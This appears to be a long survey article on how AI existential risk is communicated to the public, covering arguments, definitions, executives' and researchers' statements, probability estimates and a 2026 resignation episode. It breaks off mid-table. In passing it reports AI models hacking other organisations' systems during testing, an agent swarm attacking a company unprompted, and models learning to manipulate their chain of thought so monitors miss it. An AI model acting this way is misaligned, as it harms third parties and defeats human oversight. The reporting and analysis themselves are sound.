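# Public communication about AI existential risk and the part AI developers play in it

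## The claim, the speakers and the forums

In public communication about AI existential risk, people tell a general audience that advanced AI could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without power over its own future. The idea is as old as computing, but for decades it circulated mainly among academics and enthusiasts. Since 2023, many of its most prominent proponents have come from developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. This has given the claim a much larger audience, but has also made it harder to judge because some of the people issuing the warning also sell AI.

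The claim has two main forms. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. The other is misuse, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon.

### Loss of control

The reasoning begins with how developers train AI models. They reward outputs that score well on some measure, rather than writing out a model's behaviour line by line, and the measure can miss what they wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. In another experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored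 it and went to the old spot. Researchers call a system "misaligned" when its goals conflict with what its developers or users intended.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei sets out the usual argument that AI models may seek power. Developers train a model on many kinds of tasks, and gaining power helps with almost all of them, so the model may acquire a general tendency to seek power and carry it from training into the world at the expense of humans. Amodei does not accept this as proof that disaster is inevitable. He calls it "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" and objects that it assumes a single narrow goal, while real models pick up a jumble of humanlike traits from the text they learn from. He is still worried, but on looser grounds. Models develop many strange behaviours, some of these will be both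 persistent and destructive, and the damage they can do grows with the models' abilities.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a misaligned AI system could cause a catastrophe only if it also had the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and the access needed to do harm. The report's experts, using evidence from before December 2025, saw early signs of the relevant abilities, but at levels too low for loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an explainer for the Associated Press (AP), Veiga (2026) connected these incidents with the fear that AI could escape control, but added that people had disabled some of the guardrails beforehand. Some researchers think AI could plausibly cause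 human extinction, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Misuse

Building a biological weapon takes knowledge, practised laboratory skill, equipment and controlled materials. The misuse argument is that AI can supply the knowledge and some of the skill, and so increase the number of people able to build one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* summarises a more recent international consensus, in which experts warn that AI progress at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise an attacker needs.

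Other experts answer that novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out difficult procedures. The experimental evidence is mixed. Early studies compared people who had an AI model with people who had only the internet, and found little or no difference. A later study found that AI helped substantially, but it used stand-in tasks because a realistic trial could break national security laws or weapons treaties.

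Amodei lists another kind of misuse, in which a dictator or a company uses AI to dominate the rest of the world. None of these arguments about misuse depends on what goals an AI might have, so a listener can accept them and still dismiss loss of control as science fiction.

### Extinction, existential and catastrophic risk

Extinction risk is the risk that all humans die. Existential risk is broader. Nick Bostrom's 2002 philosophical paper *Existential Risks* defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives another reason not to equate the two terms. Humanity will die out someday anyway, if only through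 the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction is a catastrophe in a sense that matters for decisions. Catastrophic risk, the loosest of the three terms, covers serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not people recover, and has no agreed threshold.

An existential catastrophe does not have to involve mass death. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) contrasts sudden takeovers with scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and government bit by bit until institutions no longer serve human interests and nobody can reverse the process. Jedlička finds these scenarios implausible as they stand, because in them society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition.

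Journalists often use the terms interchangeably. One article by Veiga refers to a threat to humanity's survival, an irreversible catastrophic event, the subjugation of the human race and the downfall of civilisation. His example of misuse is a disease that kills most of the world's population. By Bostrom's test, that would be existential only if the survivors could never rebuild. The distinction matters most when speakers give a probability of an AI catastrophe, often called p(doom), as many do. A 10% chance of extinction is a much stronger claim than a 10% chance of some global catastrophe.

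### From Turing to September 2026

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing (1951) put the idea to listeners of a BBC radio programme on which a guest's talk was followed by a panel discussion. He assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible, and concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) complained that the public took false comfort in believing that a machine can produce only what people put into it. He argued that machines may act too fast for anyone to intervene, so people must make sure beforehand that the goal they give a machine is what they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". Both warnings have become starker in retelling. Veiga presents Turing's conclusion as unconditional, and has Wiener warn of machines with objectives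 of their own, when Wiener worried mainly about machines that carry out their instructions too literally.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wider readership, and by 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were voicing similar concerns. The argument reached a mass audience in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In March an open letter called for a halt to the training of advanced AI, and in May the heads of several developers signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Amodei writes that by 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI, not its risks, were driving many political decisions.

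The warnings returned in September 2026. Days after an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He cautioned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), a local station's version of the AP story, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as writing that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development, though he accepted some regulation.

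### Who speaks

Company heads such as Amodei and Altman can make national news with an essay or a post. Researchers inside the companies know unreleased systems first-hand, but they depend on their employers for income, and some speak freely only after they leave. Academics disagree in public. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, both warn of extinction, while Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize with them, is among the best-known doubters. Campaigners work through organisations that exist to spread the warning or act on it. These organisations include the Center for AI Safety; the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, which made public communication a priority in 2023–2024.

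Sceptics doubt the risk itself. LeCun argues that even a superintelligent machine will not want to preserve itself unless someone programs it to. Others said in 2023 that AI with general human-level ability was too far off to worry about, but the speed of progress since then has weakened that position.

Other critics put present harms first, meaning the damage AI already does or is about to do, such as bias, disinformation and job loss. They need not deny that AI could become dangerous later. Many hold the distraction hypothesis, that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. Some also suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reviews work by Johnson and Verdicchio, who make a related point about responsibility: debates on AI risk can mistake the autonomy of machines for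 the autonomy of the humans who drive technological harm.

### Where they speak

The forums differ in their audiences and in how much argument they allow. An open letter may be only one sentence long and relies on its signatures to persuade. Books, podcasts and essays let a speaker explain at length, usually with no opponent present. In a debate or panel, speakers face an opponent but have less time. Films can reach people who would never read a book on AI. Company heads and their employees address the public directly on social media. Hearings and summits have a smaller audience, but it includes officials who can act on what they hear.

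Material also gets shorter as it passes from one forum to the next. A day after Amodei's essay came out, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it to readers of the business magazine *Fortune* more for its remedies than for its warnings. Someone who saw only that headline would learn that a company head was worried, but not that he rejects the view that doom is inevitable.

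### Terms from communication research

Framing means choosing which aspects of a subject to stress, and it can change how an audience judges the subject. A reporter can present the July 2026 break-ins as machines escaping human control or as companies switching off their own safeguards. Both accounts can be accurate, but they suggest different culprits and remedies. *Method, Mind, and Morality* mentions an earlier scheme of four narratives for AI news as a whole: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the view that faster AI progress is better), immediate societal risks, and a balance of risks.

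Agenda-setting is the media's influence on which subjects people think about, regardless of what they conclude. ABC News ran Veiga's explainer under the headline *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) on the same day as ABC11 in North Carolina, so a national and a local audience were presented with the same question.

An elite cue is a signal from a prominent person or party that people use as a shortcut to form an opinion. A Trump supporter with no settled view of AI could take the president's September 2026 remarks as a guide without weighing any argument about the technology.

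Source credibility is how much an audience believes a speaker. It depends on how knowledgeable and how honest the speaker seems, and a speaker can seem one without the other. Few people know more about Anthropic's models than Amodei does, but a listener may suspect that his warnings about their power are also meant as advertising.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. For example, a voter may tell a pollster that AI could end humanity and then choose a candidate based on food prices.

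### Kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Who made the claim, when and in what words? | Words do not reveal motives |
| Case reports | How did one event, such as a resignation, unfold? | The case may be untypical |
| Surveys of researchers | How likely do specialists think a catastrophe is? | Many do not reply, and wording shifts the answers |
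| Studies of news coverage | Which risks appear, and whom do journalists quote? | Coverage does not show what readers took in |
| Before-and-after measurements | Did an audience change its mind during a debate or film? | Audiences select themselves, often with no comparison group |
| Randomised experiments | Did the message itself cause the change? | Settings are artificial and effects may fade |
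| Opinion polls | How many people agree, and is the number rising? | Agreement is not salience |
| Lobbying and spending records | What do companies ask for and pay for? | Disclosure is partial, and spending does not prove influence |
| Record of policy-making | Where did the claim enter hearings, summits and laws? | Other causes of a policy are hard to rule out |

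## What company heads and leading researchers have said in public

Several people who now run AI companies warned about AI before those companies existed. In October 2014, Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The two men co-founded OpenAI ten months later. They and their rivals have since published many letters, essays and posts and given many interviews, so readers can check who changed position and when.

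### Three joint statements

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused. No developer paused. Yoshua Bengio signed the letter, as did Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks earlier. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did not sign. Altman said that April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, refused to sign because he disagreed with the premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused because he thought the letter understated the danger, and wrote in *Time* that governments should shut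 down all large training runs indefinitely.

The one-sentence CAIS statement followed on 30 May 2023. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". CNN reported that hundreds of people had signed, including Altman and Hassabis. Amodei, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and two senior Microsoft executives also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did. The statement contains no probability, deadline or policy, and signing it did not commit anyone to any action.

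In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a third statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban was to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported building it. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not sign.

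Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the statement that required nothing of their companies, but not the two that would have stopped their work. A critic can take this as insincerity, but people who believe both that the danger is real and that a halt would fail would probably do the same. Amodei has since set out that position.

### Company heads who warn

Altman's tone has changed several times. In a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the takeoff towards superintelligence had started and was so far "much less weird" than one might expect. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he said AI probably would not kill everyone, and declined to give a probability. He sounded more worried by early September, when he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could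 kill us all*). By December he wanted governments to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which he found hard to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

Amodei co-wrote a 2016 paper on accidents in AI systems, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. In an October 2023 podcast, he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. That figure included misuse and conflict between states as well as faulty AI. The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026) quotes him as saying in January 2026 that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023.

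Musk has warned about AI for longer than any other company head, but four months after signing the 2023 pause letter he launched xAI to compete with the laboratories he had asked to stop. In March 2024 he told a conference that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10% or 20%. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Musk replied on X that "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, writes that Musk had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but his signature on the 2023 letter contradicts this.

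Hassabis's public statements have been steadier and less specific. In a *Time* interview published in January 2023, he argued against moving fast and breaking things with a technology this powerful. In July 2025 he declined to give a probability of catastrophe because a number would imply more precision than anyone has, but he called the risk "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. In September 2026 he backed the direction of Amodei's proposals and added that "the details need working through".

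Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now leads Microsoft's AI division, argued in the 2023 book *The Coming Wave* that people have almost never managed to contain a powerful technology but must contain AI. Much of the book is about misuse by small groups and the concentration of power. In December 2025 he said that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might "run away from us".

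### Company heads who play the danger down

In July 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta (then Facebook), said in a live broadcast that he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called them "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. In July 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would build "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He conceded in the same text that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it gave away, but he did not mention extinction.

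Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers use to train models. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. In August 2026 he said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). But in September he told CBS News that the industry should go as fast as it can, and that there was a "0% chance" of AI ending the world by 2030. He would also rather use existing laws than write new ones for AI (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). A few days later, at a business software conference, he said "Enough predictions" and called forecasts of doom "hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

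Reporters disagree on how far Huang agreed with President Trump, who phoned him on stage at another event and called fear of AI a hoax. Dina writes that Huang did not adopt the word. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* says he agreed that the warnings are a hoax, and quotes him telling Trump "you saw through all of that". Huang's words come close to agreement, but they differ from the headline's wording.

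### Four researchers

Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he could now speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had expected AI to overtake people in 30 to 50 years or more, but no longer did. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades was 10% to 20%. He gave the same range to CNN in August 2026, but Scribner quotes him as adding that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling".

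Bengio is the only one of the four who signed all three statements. In July 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. By October 2025 he argued that the figure hardly matters, because even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that he had become much more optimistic, because he thought he had found a technical route to safe AI. Few other prominent people who have warned about AI risk have publicly become less worried.

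LeCun's position has barely changed. His argument that machines have no drives unless people build them in goes back at least to 2019, when he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American*. Scribner reports that in 2026 he called any estimate of the chance of doom a wild guess and described doom as "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

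Yudkowsky wrote in a 2008 book chapter that an AI need not hate people to destroy them, since they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He and Nate Soares stated their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Amodei both warn of catastrophe but disagree about why it might happen. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, an online discussion of Amodei's January 2026 essay, one commenter answers Amodei's objection about the single narrow goal by calling that goal "a carefully argued conclusion" rather than an assumption. Other commenters mention Yudkowsky's complaints that opponents misrepresent him.

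### Amodei's plan of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He argued that since about the summer AI had been speeding up its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He also cited OpenAI's July incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. The damage was small, but he thought a more capable swarm with similar flaws could have caused a catastrophe.

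His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer gives a team of outsiders "employee-like access", so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
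2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law may forbid such agreements. For that reason, as ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) explains, the US government might have to issue waivers.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

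Amodei argued for a slowdown, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models. He wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Present models show plenty of it, and he argued that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He added that American companies should not give up more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects would then pull ahead.

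Musk, Altman and Hassabis all publicly endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz. They committed to much less than the plan called for. Altman promised only the first step, embedded evaluators. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, saying that if they didn't, people would know the proposal was "another bid for regulatory capture". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself.

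In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. He asked for mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a general mechanism for pacing. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This time he also announced delays at his own company. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones.

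### Do company heads soften their words as their firms grow?

In 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By 2025, when he led OpenAI, one of the world's most valuable private companies, he was describing a "gentle singularity." His position on regulation also changed. In 2023 he proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate, and in 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

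Company heads have not consistently played down AI risk as their companies grew. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were larger than ever and preparing to sell shares to the public, yet both of their heads used stronger language about the risk than they had a year before. Zuckerberg ridiculed the warnings in 2017 but briefly admitted safety concerns in 2025, by which time his company had grown several times over. Huang did harden against the warnings, but he did so within weeks, too quickly for Nvidia's growth to explain the change.

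The claim that company heads have retreated from their earlier positions holds up better for the remedies they propose than for their descriptions of the danger. Musk asked for a halt in 2023 and now asks for pacing. When Altman called for limits on superintelligence, he also said it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei and Hassabis never asked for a halt, so they had less to retreat from.

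Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret, because the companies grew at the same time as their models improved. A company head who became more alarmed in 2026 might have been reacting to the July break-ins, and one who became calmer in 2025 might have been reassured by models that behaved better than expected. There are too few company heads to separate the effect of company size from the effect of new evidence.

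### Do they speak differently to different audiences?

On 30 November 2026, Altman published a post for the general public on OpenAI's website, with a summary on X. On 6 December, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz released a podcast episode with him. The podcast's audience includes many investors and company founders.

| | To the public, 30 November | On the investors' podcast, 6 December |
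|---|---|---|
| Limits | "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people" | "we are going to need limits about how fast and how far" |
| Danger | People must "remain in control of the future" | Confidence that full self-improvement goes well is "not super-high" |
| Promise | Faster science, new businesses, treatments for disease, national security | Nanobots, a space elevator, a cure for the common cold |

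He asked both audiences for the same thing. On the podcast, he gave more extravagant examples of what AI will bring, but he also admitted more doubt. He did not hide the danger from investors.

An earlier pair of interviews differs more. In August 2026 Altman spoke for over an hour on David Senra's podcast about company founders. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese digest of the conversation, he said that AI becomes safer through release to real users, incident reports and constant correction, and that ChatGPT's safe use by a billion people had proved this approach right. Eleven days later the political news site Axios published *Axios interview* (Allen, 2026), in which he spoke of unknown waters, suggesting that nobody knows what comes next. On the podcast, however, the digest records that he also described two great fears, that people would lose control of AI and that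 efforts to prevent this would concentrate power in too few hands. The two interviews therefore differ in emphasis, and part of the difference may come from the editors who chose the extracts.

Altman also adjusted his words to his audience when he made his most quoted joke. At a technology conference in 2015, the same year as his blog post on threats to humanity, he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted the line eleven years later. He was more cautious with legislators. In May 2023, when a senator read him the sentence from his blog and suggested that he had meant the effect on jobs, Altman responded by discussing jobs.

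Amodei's public warning contrasts with his company's message. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) reports that he told television viewers in September 2026 that the exponential growth of AI was a "warning sign that we need to slow down". Karpf points out that Anthropic was at the same time preparing to sell shares and boasting of a total addressable market of $30 trillion, meaning the revenue it could earn if every possible customer bought its products. The two messages are compatible, since a technology that can do most human work might be both lucrative and dangerous, but an investor who saw only the market figure would not learn about the warning.

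All of these statements were public or soon became public, and a speaker on an investors' podcast knows that journalists are listening. Private presentations to investors and the risk warnings that companies must file before selling shares would be a stricter test.

### Why stated probabilities do not compare

News articles often list well-known people's estimates of AI risk side by side. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) includes a table that gives "over 0%" for Altman, 10–25% for Amodei, 10–30% for Musk and over 95% for Yudkowsky, all presented as chances of human extinction, without dates. The figures look less comparable once the original outcomes, dates and conditions are restored.

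| Speaker and date | Figure | Outcome | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, July 2023 | About 20% | A catastrophic outcome | None given |
| Amodei, October 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, including through misuse and war | None given |
| Musk, March 2024 | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | None given |
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | Within 30 years |
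| Yudkowsky, undated | Over 95% | Everyone dies | In his book, if anyone builds superintelligence |
| Huang, September 2026 | 0% | AI ends the world | By 2030 |

The figures differ most in the outcomes they cover. Amodei's would include a pandemic that was created with the help of AI but that most people survived, while Hinton's would not. Scribner notes that some speakers use "doom" to mean extinction, and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

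The period an estimate covers matters just as much. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, made headlines in September 2026 with an estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade". At a constant yearly risk, 10% per decade compounds to about 27% over thirty years, well above Hinton's range. Someone comparing only the headline numbers would conclude that the two men agree. Huang's 0% covers about four years, so it is compatible with any level of worry about 2040.

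The conditions attached to a risk estimate are easily lost. A person could agree with Yudkowsky that superintelligence would be 95% likely to kill everyone, but put the overall risk at about 48% because they believe governments have an even chance of preventing its development. In a November 2026 lecture, Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He also gave a separate estimate of "maybe 20 percent" that within a year AI would leave his listeners dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, merged the two estimates and told readers that a coin toss might be their best odds "over the next year or so".

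Critics of the numbers make similar mistakes. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later she changes it to a chance of destruction by 2030. This mistake doesn't affect her main objection, which is that a p(doom) rests only on the reputation of the person who gives it, because there is no record of AI-caused extinctions to compare with the physics and long records behind a weather forecast.

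The probability a speaker gives in public may not be their own estimate. Hinton explained in 2024 that his independent estimate was above 50%, and that he quoted a lower one because other experts were less worried. Amodei objects to the practice of giving such estimates. In his November 2026 essay he rejected the picture of AI developers rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what people do. He has not withdrawn his own estimate of 10–25%, and articles continue to repeat it.

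*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies why experts predict badly, tries to get better forecasts. He asks forecasters to name a measurable event and a deadline, then waits to see who was right. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way, because nobody would be left if it came true. Tetlock now takes part in a project that also forecasts smaller AI disasters, starting with those that kill a thousand people, hoping they reveal something about the larger ones. The project's AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

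### Private belief and motive

People on opposite sides of the argument suspect that company heads misstate their fears about AI in public, either by exaggerating them or by understating them. In September 2026, Huang suggested that AI leaders who spread doomsday stories "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, 2026). Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, wrote instead that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express more fear in private (post reproduced in Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026).

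More statements will not settle whether the warnings are sincere, because a sincere warning and a calculated one can use the same words. Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. Anthropic delayed a model, and Altman told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. Berkowitz reports that Altman gave unfinished safety work as the reason. But a delay can also win customers' trust or give a company time to finish a product, and outsiders have only the companies' own explanations of why they waited.

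## Warnings from employees and former employees

Employees of AI companies use new models before the public does and hear how managers talk about those models in private. When they warn the public, they usually do so individually, in a resignation, a post or a conversation with a reporter. Each warning is a single case, so it is weak evidence of how many colleagues agree or why an audience took notice. The best-documented case is Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026.

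### September 2026, day by day

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind*, an essay the company published on Sunday 6 September, that internal results led him to strongly expect that the pace of progress could last into recursive self-improvement. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning they write out before answering. Pachocki wrote that this check was becoming less reliable because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing any of it down. He thought that no laboratory could responsibly continue "at maximum speed for much longer", and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He did not mention extinction. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noted that OpenAI also published an account that weekend of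 how it uses AI to speed up its research.

On Tuesday 8 September, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. According to CTV News, he had considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two and was now leaving the industry. In the first of seven posts, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the third, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the stakes but were "locked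 in a race to get there first". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, quotes his suggestion that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), replied 83 minutes after the first post. He wrote that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Soon afterwards he clarified that he did not mean present models, and pointed to Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic had judged in that report, in August, that the risk of a catastrophe from the models it covered was low, according to The Rundown AI's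 *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. The California television station KEYT reported the clarification but wrongly put Hubinger's estimate at under 10%.

Other staff joined in that night and the next day. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as adding that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Zeteo reproduces several more posts. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that the fear was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his probability for literal extinction, though he found the pace frightening. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance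 of surviving. The posts are good evidence that some senior safety staff are afraid, but not that most employees are, because colleagues who disagreed had less reason to post.

On Wednesday 9 September, Coxon told Anderson Cooper on CNN that current models scared him less than the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent. The same evening, PBS News Hour ran a seven-minute segment on the story, *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), and Hinton discussed extinction on the BBC. On Thursday, in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), Coxon called today's AI safe to use but compared its development to the film *Terminator*.

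Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to Huamani (2026) for the AP report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. According to paddo, Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. Amodei published his plan for slower development on 12 September and told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The two agreed more about the danger than about the remedy, since Amodei's plan ruled out halting model training.

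By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Huamani wrote that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. The extinction claim itself drew fewer views. Zeteo's copies of the posts show 24.1 million views for Coxon's third post, which made the claim, and 40.2 million for Hubinger's reply, which quoted it. More people on X may have seen the claim through Hubinger than through Coxon, although news headlines spread it further.

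### Earlier departures

Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. In a *Fortune* article, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts at least four earlier departures or mass statements since 2023. One is a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies (more than 1,300, according to Nolan) asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg also mentions Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who left in May 2024. Sutskever is a weak example because his farewell message expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe AI.

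A warning is harder to dismiss as advertising when the speaker gave up something valuable. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that Coxon left two months before he would have owned any of his Anthropic shares.

| Speaker | What the speaker said | What the speaker gave up | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | General AI might be much closer than he had thought, and he wanted to speak freely about the risks | His job; no known loss of shares | News coverage around the world; no comparable view count |
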